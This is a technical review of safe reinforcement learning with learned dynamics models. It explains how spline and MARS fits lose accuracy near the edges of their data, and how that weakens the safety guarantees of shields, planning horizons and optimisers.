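# Errors of learned dynamics models near the edges of their input space, and what they do to safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

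## Safe reinforcement learning with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When the agent controls a car or a robot, some errors break the machine or hurt people, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning add constraints that the agent must respect. One family of methods relies on a dynamics model, a function learned from data that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the model predicts that an action leads into danger, the system blocks it.

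Safe reinforcement learning with a learned model depends on the model's predictions, whose accuracy varies across the input space. Splines and similar regression methods often fit worst near the edges of their data, where there are few or no examples. Dangerous states often lie there too, because an agent that behaves well seldom visits them. How much these errors weaken a safety guarantee depends on what the guarantee assumes about the model's error.

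### A car under a speed limit

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, use an example simple enough to carry the definitions. A car has to reach the end of a straight road as quickly as possible without breaking a speed limit. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and its action is an acceleration a. At each time step the two variables change as follows, where the prime marks the next value and w is a random disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01:

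x′ = x + 0.1v
v′ = v + 0.1a + w

A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The reward could be the distance covered in a step, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The constraint is v ≤ 1. States with v above 1 are unsafe, and each time step the real car spends in one is a constraint violation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates only the final policy. In safe exploration, the agent should commit few or no safety violations both during and after training. Anderson and colleagues treat training as a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N. The last should earn the highest return, and every policy from π₁ onwards should have less than a fixed small probability of being in an unsafe state. They exempt π₀ because the agent has no information about its environment at that point. Other researchers require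 safety from the first step and rely on prior knowledge to achieve it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) assumes an initial policy that already keeps the system stable in some small region.

### The training loop

Systems that learn a model and use it for safety mostly run through the same cycle. In SPICE, the system of Anderson and colleagues, it goes like this:

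1. The agent drives the real car and stores each transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. A regression method fits a dynamics model to all the transitions stored so far.
3. A standard learning algorithm improves the policy on simulated drives inside the model, where a crash harms nobody.
4. A shield, a component that checks each proposed action against the model and replaces it if it looks unsafe, goes between the improved policy and the real car.
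5. The agent drives again with the shield on, adds the new transitions to the old ones, and the cycle returns to step 2.

SPICE gathers ten real episodes for each model update and then runs 70 simulated ones. The first round has no shield, because there is no model yet to check against. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a similar loop with a Gaussian process model instead. It keeps the simulated runs short, 16 steps by default, because errors build up over longer ones.

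*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how errors in learned models lead to unsafe decisions, distinguishes planning with a model, where the system queries the model when it makes a decision, from learning in imagination, where the model only supplies training experience. SPICE does both. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. SPICE's shield, which should block those actions, uses the same model and so may miss them.

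### Shields

Suppose the car travels at v = 0.9 and the policy selects a = 1. A shield that uses the car's equations and allows for the worst disturbance requires 0.9 + 0.1a + 0.01 ≤ 1, so it rejects any a above 0.9, including the policy's choice. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists three remedies. Action replacement substitutes some safe action, such as braking. Action projection picks the closest safe action, here a = 0.9. Action masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

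The shield's horizon is the number of future steps it checks. With a horizon of two, the shield must also find a second action that keeps the car legal, and the allowance for disturbances doubles to 0.02. After a first acceleration of 0.9, the car would then have to brake by at least 0.1. A longer horizon lets the shield detect states with no safe continuation, but prediction errors also grow with every step.

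The alternative to a shield is to include the constraint in the learning objective, for instance as a penalty for violations. Goodall compared the two approaches on a speed-limit task of this kind. The shielded agent had a mean return of 23.0 and a safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training. An agent with a penalty whose weight adapts during learning had a return of 22.9 and a safety probability of 0.000. The comparison somewhat favors the shield, since Goodall supplied it with a trusted backup controller that the other agent lacked. Still, the similar returns show that return was a poor indicator of whether an agent kept to the speed limit on this task.

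*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the usual sources of a shield's knowledge: a dynamics model, a safe set fixed in advance or an outside supervisor. REVEL, the forerunner of SPICE, uses a dynamics model written by hand (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, 2020). For each of ten test environments, Anderson and colleagues derived from the physics a function that returns a set of possible next states. This set must contain every state the real environment could move to next. If it does, the guarantee holds in the worst case and involves no probabilities, but an expert has to write such a function for every new environment. SPICE learns the model from data instead, so its guarantee is statistical.

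### What the guarantee assumes

In words, the usual guarantee runs: if the one-step prediction error is at most ε for every state and action, with probability at least 1 − δ, then the shielded system stays safe with a stated probability. Write M(s, a) for the predicted next state and s′ for the real one. The version that Anderson and colleagues prove is then:

If, for every state s and action a, the learned model M predicts the next state s′ to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, then the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^i.

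If the model's error never exceeds ε, the system stays safe, because the shield allows an action only if every state within ε of the prediction is acceptable, and the real next state is one of those. If the error can exceed ε with probability at most δ at each step, it stays within ε, and the system stays safe, for i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. This is about 0.95 for δ = 0.01 and five steps, the horizon that Anderson and colleagues used in their experiments. The theorem covers only steps within the horizon, and it requires a starting state from which the shield can keep finding safe actions.

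Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error stays within β·σ(s, a) for all states, actions and rounds of training at once, where σ is the model's estimate of its own uncertainty and β is a scaling factor. This bound can be tight where data are plentiful and loose where they are scarce, and the risk δ does not compound from step to step. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) makes the same assumption and describes it as "very common in literature". Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. The sets contain the true values with a chosen confidence, and with the same confidence their shield keeps the probability of safety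 above a chosen threshold. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates could violate safety.

All of these guarantees require the error bound to hold for every state and action, so a small average error is not enough. Suppose the car's learned model is excellent up to v = 0.85 and underestimates the next speed by 0.03 above that. At v = 0.9 with a = 1, the model predicts 0.97. The shield adds its allowance of 0.01, gets 0.98 and permits the action. The real speed lands between 0.99 and 1.01, over the limit whenever the disturbance is positive. If one test transition in a hundred comes from this range of speeds, the fault adds only 0.0003 to the average error, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect it. The theorem is still correct, but this model does not meet its condition, so the theorem does not guarantee the car's safety.

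The requirement is this strong because nobody knows in advance which states the agent will visit. The policy changes in every round, and the reward in this example encourages driving the car towards the limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that a safe region can grow only if the model generalises to states that the agent has never visited, some of them possibly unsafe. They call this impossible without further assumptions, so they assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in state or action changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.

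Goodall's theorem relies on a weaker condition, since it needs the error bound only along the predicted trajectory that the shield is checking. This helps less than one might hope near the safety limit, because the shield's purpose is to check trajectories that run towards that limit.

The proof does not show whether a given model meets the condition. Ganguly and colleagues note that the condition holds for dynamics in certain well-behaved classes of functions, and that users of neural networks can recalibrate one-step predictions. Anderson and colleagues assume it for the models that SPICE learns. Goodall reports that the shield had temporary violations early in training, while the model was still poorly calibrated, but ended training without any.

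### Three edges

Three borders matter for these models, and they are easy to confuse. The *edge of the data* surrounds the region where the model has training examples, and it moves during training as the agent visits new states. The *observation bounds* are the smallest and largest values a state variable can take, as set by the simulator or the machine. The *safety limit* is the border a person chooses between safe and unsafe states.

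The test environments that Goodall describes show how far apart the last two can lie:

| Task and variable | Observation bounds | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Road: speed | −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.01 and 0.01 |
| Cart-pole: position of the cart | −4.8 and 4.8 | −2.4 and 2.4 |
| Mountain car: position | −1.2 and 0.6 | −1.2 |

The road task is the speed-limit task in other units, and its observation bound is ten times the speed limit. Goodall's equations imply that, without disturbances, a car at full throttle from the start reaches the goal at a speed of about 0.034. Even driving this way would therefore produce no data for most of the speeds the observation bound allows. With a working shield, the data stop at about 0.01, which is close to the speed limit and far below the observation bound.

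In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode ends as soon as the system leaves the safe set. No recorded cart position can therefore lie more than one time step beyond the limit of 2.4, which keeps the edge of the training data close to the edge of the safe set.

In mountain car, the safety limit and an observation bound are the same number. An underpowered car rocks back and forth in a valley to gain momentum, and it must not hit the wall on the left. In the standard version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the simulator clips the position at −1.2 and sets the velocity to zero on impact. A car at −1.19 with a new velocity of −0.05 would reach −1.24 by the ordinary equation of motion, but the simulator stops it at −1.2. The dynamics therefore change abruptly at the wall, and a model that fits the open valley well can be wrong there.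 The training data reach this limit only if the agent has already hit the wall. If the shield has kept it away, the data stop a little short of where the dynamics change.

### Missing data and noise

A prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the environment. The disturbance w in the car's equation is random, so more driving data does not make its next value predictable. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A model trained without data above v = 0.95 may be wrong there even if the car behaves perfectly regularly. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines the two along these lines and adds that the division depends on the chosen class of models. If the road has slopes and the model takes only speed and acceleration as inputs, the effect of the slopes looks like noise. A model that also takes the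 slope as an input can learn this effect.

The guarantees differ in whether the model error they bound includes the disturbance. In SPICE, the error is the distance between the predicted and the real next state, disturbance included, so ε for the car cannot fall below 0.01 even with a perfect model. Berkenkamp and colleagues bound only the distance between the model and the true function. This difference matters when choosing ε. The scatter of the data around the model in the middle of the speed range is a fair estimate of the noise if the noise is similar everywhere. It does not show how wrong the model is at speeds the car has never reached.

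More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although it is the standard remedy and many authors even define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which an unknown quantity affects outcomes only at one input, and the training data never include that input. More data of the same kind leaves the uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation at the missing input removes it. A shielded car has much the same problem. The better its shield keeps it below the limit, the fewer transitions it records just above the limit, so further rounds of the same training loop do little to correct the model there.

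## Fitting a spline near the edge of its data

A spline is one way to fit a dynamics model to the stored transitions. It is a function made of simple pieces, often straight lines or cubics, that join at points called knots, so it can bend sharply in one region and stay straight in another. It becomes less reliable near the edge of the data because the data lie on only one side and few points may lie beyond the last knot. Outside the data, its predictions depend entirely on the form of the function. The true dynamics may also have a kink at an observation bound, which the fit smooths over.

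### Hinge functions and MARS

The basic component is the hinge function, h(z) = max(0, z). With z = x − t it is zero below the knot t and rises with slope 1 above it. Its mirror image, h(t − x), is zero above the knot. The documentation of py-earth, a Python package for fitting such functions, gives this example:

y = 1 − 2h(1 − x) + ½h(x − 1)

This function rises with slope 2 up to the knot at x = 1 and with slope ½ after it.

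Friedman (1990), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, introduced a method, MARS for short, that chooses the hinges from the data. SPICE uses it for its dynamics model. The fitted function is a constant plus a weighted sum of hinge products:

f(x) = a₀ + Σₘ aₘ Bₘ(x), where Bₘ(x) = Πₖ h( s(k,m) · (x_v(k,m) − t(k,m)) )

In the k-th factor of the m-th product, v(k,m) is the index of an input variable, t(k,m) is the knot, and s(k,m) is +1 or −1, depending on which way the hinge rises. A variable appears at most once in each product. For the car of the previous section, one term might be h(v − 0.8) · h(a − 0.5), which is zero unless the car is both fast and accelerating hard.

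MARS finds these terms in two passes. The forward pass starts with the constant. At each step, it tries multiplying each term already in the model by a mirrored pair of hinges. It tests every variable not yet in that term, with each of the variable's recorded values as the knot. It refits the coefficients each time and adds the pair that reduces the error most. The old term stays in the model, so later steps can build on it. By design, the pass adds too many terms, typically twice as many as the best model has.

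The backward pass removes terms one by one, always the one whose removal harms the fit least. From the resulting sequence of models it returns the one with the lowest generalised cross-validation score (GCV), which estimates the error on new data:

GCV = (mean squared residual) / (1 − C/N)²

Here N is the number of observations, and C is the number of parameters plus about three for each term, because the method also searched for that term's knot. With 200 observations and ten terms besides the constant, C is 11 + 30 = 41, so the score is 58% above the mean squared residual. The method keeps a term only if it improves the average fit enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

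The score protects well against fitting structure that isn't there. When Friedman applied MARS to pure noise, more than half of the fits scored no better than a constant. But the score estimates an average error, and the guarantees in the previous section require a bound on the error at every point. Friedman reports that the largest contribution to the average error comes from points near the boundaries of the domain, and calls this "end effects".

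### Data on one side only

One way to predict the next speed is to average the recorded next speeds of nearby points. In the middle of the data, slower neighbours lower the average and faster ones raise it, so these effects cancel. At the top edge every neighbour is slower, so the prediction is too low. The error is about 0.05 if the next speed roughly equals the current one and the method averages over a window of 0.1 below the edge. The usual correction, which Friedman credits to William Cleveland, is to fit a line to the neighbours instead of averaging them.

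Fitting a line removes this bias if the true function is straight, but random error still grows towards the edges. An error in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, which moves its ends the most.

Let n points lie evenly spread on [−1, 1], and let each observation carry independent noise of variance σ². Write the fitted polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials:

P₀ = 1, P₁ = x, P₂ = (3x² − 1)/2, P₃ = (5x³ − 3x)/2

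Over the interval, the product of two different Legendre polynomials averages to zero, and the square of Pₖ averages to 1/(2k + 1). For many evenly spread points, averages over the data are nearly the same. Least squares can then estimate each coefficient separately:

cₖ = (2k + 1) · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ Pₖ(xᵢ)

The noise gives cₖ a variance of (2k + 1)² · σ²/n · 1/(2k + 1) = (2k + 1)σ²/n, and the errors of different coefficients are uncorrelated. James (2021), in *Moving Beyond Linearity*, gives the general rule for the variance of a fit at a point, which combines the variances and covariances of all coefficients. Here the covariances vanish, so the variance of a cubic fit is

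Var f(x) = (σ²/n) · (1 + 3P₁(x)² + 5P₂(x)² + 7P₃(x)²)

For a line, the sum stops after the second term and equals 1 + 3x². In units of σ²/n, the variances are:

| Point | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, x = 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Edge, x = 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Just outside, x = 1.2 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Far outside, x = 2 | 13 | 2,187 |

Every Legendre polynomial equals 1 at x = 1, so the variance at the edge, in units of σ²/n, is 1 + 3 = 4 for the line and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 for the cubic. A polynomial of degree d has a variance of (d + 1)²σ²/n at the edge, but its average variance over the interval is only (d + 1)σ²/n. With 100 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the cubic's standard error is 0.015 at the centre, 0.04 at the edge and 0.08 at x = 1.2.

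These figures are optimistic because they assume that the true function is a line or a cubic and that the data are as dense at the edge as elsewhere. Real data are often sparser there. James fits a fourth-degree polynomial in age to the probability that a man earns more than $250,000 a year. The sample has 3,000 men but only 79 such earners, and the confidence interval is wide, especially at the oldest ages.

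More input variables make the problem worse. If data fill a box evenly, 10% of the points lie in the top or bottom 5% of any single variable's range. With ten variables, 65% of the points lie in the top or bottom 5% of at least one variable's range. Friedman gives this as a reason end effects are especially severe in high dimensions.

### Few points beyond the last knot

Knots let a spline follow local changes, but each piece then depends more heavily on the points inside it. Suppose a spline of straight pieces has its last knot at t, and m evenly spread points lie between t and the edge. If the other data fixed the height at t perfectly, only the slope of the last piece would be uncertain, and the variance at the edge would be 3σ²/m. If the last piece were fitted to its own points alone, the variance would be 4σ²/m, as in the table. The spline's actual variance at the edge lies between these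 values.

The total number of observations has almost no effect on the standard error at the edge. With 1,000 observations, nine of them beyond the last knot, that error is about 0.6σ. A single line fitted to all 1,000 points would have a standard error of 0.06σ there. For a spline of cubic pieces, the same argument gives a variance between 7σ²/m and 16σ²/m, so with nine points the standard error at the edge is about as large as the noise in one observation.

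This calculation treats the knot as fixed in advance, whereas MARS searches for the position that fits best. Without a limit on knot positions, a hinge could bend to follow a single observation. If the observations at the last five speeds happen to have positive errors, a hinge just below those speeds reduces the residuals, and the model predicts a steep rise beyond the data. Friedman points out that no smoother can distinguish a sharp feature of the true function from a run of errors with the same sign.

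Milborrow, Hastie and Tibshirani (2026) warn in *Package {earth}*, the manual of the main MARS package for the statistics language R, that the usual quality measures, R² and its GCV-based counterpart, do not indicate overfitting near the edges. They suggest plotting the model and looking for sharp hinges there. Nine points in 1,000 have little effect on an average, and an overfitted hinge reduces the residuals at those points.

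Error bars that widen away from the data could at least show the user where predictions are less reliable. Gaussian process models have such error bars, but spline models often assume the same residual variance everywhere, as Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) note in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*.

### Extrapolation and corners

Outside the data, a hinge either stays at zero or continues with its last slope. This is harmless where the true function continues the same way. The car's speed equation is linear, so a correct slope remains correct at any speed. If drag increases at high speed, or a motor reaches its maximum torque, the error grows at least in proportion to the distance from the data.

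Products of hinges grow faster still. Along either variable alone, h(x₁ − t₁) · h(x₂ − t₂) is a straight line. When both variables increase together, the product grows with the square of the distance from the knots. Ki, Fang and Guntuboyina (2021), in *MARS via Lasso*, print a fitted model that shows how this works. They used earth to predict the weekly earnings of 25,437 men from years of experience x₁ and years of education x₂. One of the seven hinge terms is

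−2.7663 · h(x₁ − 40) · h(x₂ − 6)

At 50 years of experience and 12 of education, this term lowers the prediction by 166. At 60 and 18, twice as far beyond both knots, the reduction is 664. For a man with 18 years of education, the complete formula gives a wage of 1,143 at 40 years of experience, 370 at 60 and −16 at 70. A man with that much education and 70 years of experience would be over ninety, so the negative wage would hardly matter in a study of the workforce. But a dynamics model can be just as wrong in a corner that the agent can reach, such as high speed combined with full throttle.

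A corner of the input space can be empty even if each variable has data over its whole range. Masselot, Chebana and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning approaches to identify thresholds in a heat-health warning system context*, used MARS to look for temperatures above which mortality rises sharply. MARS chooses each knot from the full range of its variable, so the region beyond the most extreme knots of several variables may contain no observations. In those cases they chose lower knots that left more than five observations beyond all of them. A shield can't use this remedy if the agent's next action leads into the empty corner.

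A software setting sometimes determines how the spline extrapolates. Suppose the best knot for speed is the smallest speed in the data, say 0.1. Within the data, h(v − 0.1) and a plain linear term in v give the same predictions, so no test on the training data can show which is better. Below 0.1, the hinge is flat, while the linear term keeps falling. According to Milborrow and colleagues, earth uses the linear term by default and the hinge if the user turns off the Auto.linpreds option.

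Small changes in the data can have similar effects. *Notes on the earth package* (Milborrow, 2021) explains that when the inputs are perturbed slightly, the forward pass can select somewhat different terms and knots with similar scores. Two such models may agree closely where there are data and still disagree beyond them.

### Kinks at observation bounds

Simulators and machines often limit a variable abruptly. A speed governor, for instance, turns a smooth rise in speed into a flat line. This problem differs from thin data because the true function changes at the edge.

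If an input x is spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the output equals x up to 0.9 and stays at 0.9 above that, the best straight line explains more than 99.9% of the output's variance. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.012, but at x = 1 it predicts 0.99 instead of 0.9, an error of 0.09. At the kink and just below it, the line is too low, predicting 0.891 instead of 0.9 at x = 0.9. More data would not change these numbers, since they come from fitting a line to a bent function. A shield enforcing a speed limit near the kink would therefore use a model that slightly underestimates the speed, which is the dangerous direction.

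MARS can fit this example exactly with a single hinge whose knot is at 0.9, but its forward pass has to find that knot. By default, py-earth ends the pass once R² exceeds 0.999 or a step raises it by less than 0.001. Suppose the governor works in both directions and clips the output at −0.9 and 0.9. Each step adds one knot. After the first step, R² is above 0.999, so the pass stops and leaves an error of about 0.09 at one end. With noisy data, R² stays lower, but the second knot would still raise it by less than 0.0005, so the second rule ends the pass. The user can lower the 0.001 threshold, but MARS then adds more hinges that follow noise elsewhere.

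Kinks that involve two variables are harder to fit. In mountain car, the next position is the larger of −1.2 and the sum of the current position and the new velocity, so the bend runs diagonally across the plane of position and velocity. Every MARS hinge bends at a fixed value of a single variable, so the bends of a MARS model run parallel to the axes, and a finite number of them can only approximate a diagonal bend. The velocity is even harder to fit, because it jumps to zero when the car hits the wall, and sums of hinge products are always continuous. Close to the wall, any MARS model must therefore be wrong by at least half the height of the jump on at least one side of it.

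Predicting several outputs at once can weaken the signal further. Milborrow explains that earth gives all outputs the same hinges, with different coefficients, and chooses the hinges by the total error. Earth does not rescale the outputs automatically, so an output with a large variance has more influence on that choice. In mountain car, positions span 1.8 units and velocities only 0.14, so unless the user rescales them, the jump in velocity would have very little influence on where the knots go.

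A model can therefore fit well on average and still miss a kink. Finding out how often this happens in trained dynamics models requires measuring their error near the bounds. Friedman discusses sharp features in general and does not study clipped dynamics.

### Remedies and what they cost

A natural cubic spline is a cubic spline that is straight beyond its outermost knots. This removes the quadratic and cubic terms at both ends, which frees four parameters for knots elsewhere. In *Ex. 5.3*, a worked solution to an exercise from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, an ordinary and a natural cubic spline each have six parameters. The ordinary one has two knots, and the natural one has six, including the two at its boundaries. Outside the data, the variance of a straight piece grows with the square of the distance, compared with the sixth power for a cubic piece.

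A natural spline sets the second derivative to zero at both ends, which biases the fit where the true function is curved at the edge. *Error estimates for splines with more boundary conditions* describes a natural spline through points of the exponential function on [0, 2π], where the true second derivative at the right end is about 535. The spline's error is fairly large, and a spline with the correct slopes at both ends does better. In *Cubic splines*, Driscoll and Braun prefer a different end condition for the same kind of problem because it is more accurate at individual points. Both examples use exact data. With noisy data, the natural spline's lower variance can outweigh its bias, so natural splines are most useful for noisy systems and least useful for precise simulators.

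Friedman built MARS from straight pieces partly because they are linear near the boundary without any extra condition. A product of hinges also has at most slope 1 in each factor. An optional last step rounds off the bends to make the first derivative continuous. It doesn't change the behaviour far from the knots, but it also rounds off real kinks. py-earth offers this step but leaves it off by default, and the R package does not have it.

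MARS also limits how close a knot may come to the edge. The setting is called endspan, and it is the smallest number of observations between the outermost knot and the end of the data. Friedman derives it by comparing the signs of the errors to coin tosses. To keep the probability of being misled by a run at the ends below about α, with n input variables, the formula is

endspan = 3 − log₂(α/n)

The formula gives nine observations for the car's three inputs (position, velocity and acceleration) and α = 0.05. It is approximate because it uses only the signs of the errors. Milborrow and colleagues double the number for products of hinges, because their simulations sometimes produced overfitted products that depended on a few cases at the boundary.

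Endspan counts observations, whatever distance they span. If only eight recorded transitions have a speed above 0.8, no knot can lie there, and a single straight piece must cover the range from 0.8 to the speed limit. The model then cannot represent a kink at 0.95, however many transitions the agent collects at lower speeds. Reducing endspan would allow a knot at the kink, but it would also allow one that fits a run of noise.

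A smoothing spline limits roughness more softly, by minimising the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the integral of the squared second derivative. Shalizi (2019), in *Splines*, compares λ to the stiffness of a wooden strip, since a stiffer strip makes a straighter curve between the points. Beyond the last observation, any curvature would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so the spline continues as a straight line. The penalty reduces the variance at the edge, but it also spreads a real kink over a wider region, and the same λ must be used at the edge and in the middle.

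Ki and colleagues apply a penalty to MARS itself. They replace the two passes with one optimisation over all possible hinge products and limit the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. They prove that the average squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of observations, and they know of no such result for the usual MARS. Because the result concerns an average, it does not bound the error at a particular edge. The limit on the coefficients exempts products of plain linear terms, so a model can still grow quadratically in the corners.

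The most direct remedy is to collect more data at the edges. For a line on [−1, 1], placing half of the observations at each end reduces the variance at the edge from 4σ²/n to 2σ²/n and leaves the variance at the centre at σ²/n. For a cubic, a quarter of the observations can go at each of −1, −0.447, 0.447 and 1. The cubic then passes through the four group averages, so its variance at the edge is 4σ²/n instead of 16σ²/n. At x = 1.2 the variance falls from 64σ²/n to about 17σ²/n, and at the centre it rises from 2.25σ²/n to 3.25σ²/n. Placing more points near the edges also helps when the data have no noise. Math for College's *Higher Order Interpolation is a Bad Idea* gives an example of high-degree polynomial interpolation in which replacing evenly spaced points with points that crowd towards the ends reduces the maximum error from about 700,000 to 0.0001.

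Such designs are good only if the assumed form is right. Observations at two points cannot show that the true function is curved, and observations at four points cannot show that it differs from a cubic, so a kink between the points would go unnoticed. The designs also require choosing the inputs freely, which an agent behind a shield cannot do near the safety limit, because it would have to break the limit to record transitions on both sides.

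## How a local model error reaches the plan and the constraint

A spline can fit most of its data well and still be far off near the edge. Small errors grow when the model predicts many steps ahead, and optimisers tend to select actions whose value the model overestimates. The best plans often run along the safety limit, where a small error can be enough to make a plan unsafe. A shield keeps the agent away from the states where data are missing, so the error can persist.

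### Accumulation over the horizon

To predict several steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's output back in as its next input. From the second step on, the model starts from a slightly wrong state, so each prediction carries forward the earlier error and adds a new one. How fast the earlier error can grow depends on the model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states under the same action.

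Let f be the true dynamics without noise, sₖ the real state after k steps, ŝₖ the predicted one and eₖ the distance between them. Both start from the same state, so e₀ = 0. If the one-step error is at most ε everywhere, then

eₖ₊₁ = |M(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)|
≤ |M(ŝₖ, aₖ) − M(sₖ, aₖ)| + |M(sₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)|
≤ L·eₖ + ε

This gives e₁ ≤ ε, e₂ ≤ ε(1 + L), e₃ ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

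For L = 1 the sum is simply Hε. With ε = 0.01 the bound takes these values:

| L | H = 5 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.57 |

A shield that enforces v ≤ 1 with L = 1.1 and a horizon of 20 steps would have to keep the predicted speed at the last step below 0.43. SPICE uses a horizon of only five steps.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version that also covers random dynamics, and shows that L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's. This helps with splines, because a hinge that follows noise at the edge makes the model steep there even if the real dynamics are not. In mountain car only the model's constant can be used, because the real dynamics have no finite constant at the wall, where velocity jumps. The jump can be as large as 0.07,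 so ε for a continuous model is at least 0.035.

The bound is tight for deterministic linear models. In other cases errors may partly cancel, and *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that the bound does not account for this and can be conservative.

The same derivation works if the error differs from step to step. An error made in step j can grow by a factor of up to L^(H−j) by step H. Suppose L is again 1.1 and the error is 0.01 in every step except the fifth, where the trajectory crosses the edge of the data and the error is 0.1. That one larger error raises the bound at step 20 by about two thirds, from 0.57 to 0.95.

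How quickly prediction error grows over the horizon varies a lot between models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compares four learned models in simple physical environments. MoSim had a relatively low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially over longer ones. The errors of the other three grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object comes to rest whatever the model predicted earlier. In *SkyJEPA*'s (2026) quadrotor experiments, a model that predicts the state directly added about 0.14 to its pose error per step around step 30, while one that predicts in a learned internal representation added about 0.06.

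The usual response is to keep simulated runs short, as *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) does for a four-legged robot after measuring how the error grows with the horizon. But in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with one-step models became clearly worse even when the simulated horizon grew only from one step to five. A shield has an advantage because it observes the real state at every step and starts again from e₀ = 0, so errors accumulate only within its own horizon.

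### Selection by the optimiser

An optimiser compares many actions and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. That action may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its outcome. The more the model's errors vary across actions, the more often overestimation is the reason.

An optimiser can favour actions near the edge of the input space even when they are no better than the others. In an example with 100 equally good actions, 95 lie in a region with plenty of data, where the model's error about an action's value has a standard deviation of 0.01. The other five lie near the edge, where the standard deviation is 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the optimiser picks one of the five edge actions about 92% of the time, and the model overestimates the chosen action's value by about 0.12 on average.

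In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in planners that use learned dynamics models, also called world models, to predict compressed representations of camera images. In each of 30 rounds, the main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next round's sequences near them. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round. When the task was to steer through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

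The predicted cost was about as low for the failing plans as for the successful ones, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Restricting each action to the range of the training data reduced the losses on the wall task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a cube-moving task, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, a problem similar to the empty corners described in the previous section. Much of the problem on the wall task came from position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, which shows that faulty data, like missing data, can create errors that a planner exploits.

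Longer search is not harmful in itself. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests robot planners with a learned scoring function rather than a learned dynamics model. Searching harder reduced the true return on all but one task with the learned scorer, but maintained or improved it on all but one task with a perfect scorer.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model which is wrong in any way that matters for ranking policies will rank some pair of policies the wrong way round, provided that the set of policies is rich enough. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state is rich enough, and so is the set of nearly optimal ones. Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also derives how far ahead an agent can plan without large ones. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest total variation distance between the model and the environment,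 meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the next step. The model and the environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than g each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is at most

[(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/D)] / 2

For γ = 0.9, returns go up to 10, and D must be at most 0.012 to exclude reversals larger than 1. For γ = 0.99, returns go up to 100, and D must be at most 0.0011 to exclude reversals larger than 10. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and D is a maximum over all of them, so one badly modelled state at the edge can determine its value.

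Some systems largely avoid exploiting errors in their learned models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, and attributed this to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

### Plans along the safety limit

In the speed-limit task the reward is the distance covered, so the best legal plan accelerates to v = 1 and stays there. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for constraints that limit the expected total cost. If the constraint is active, meaning that removing it would allow a higher reward, every optimal policy has an expected total cost exactly at the limit.

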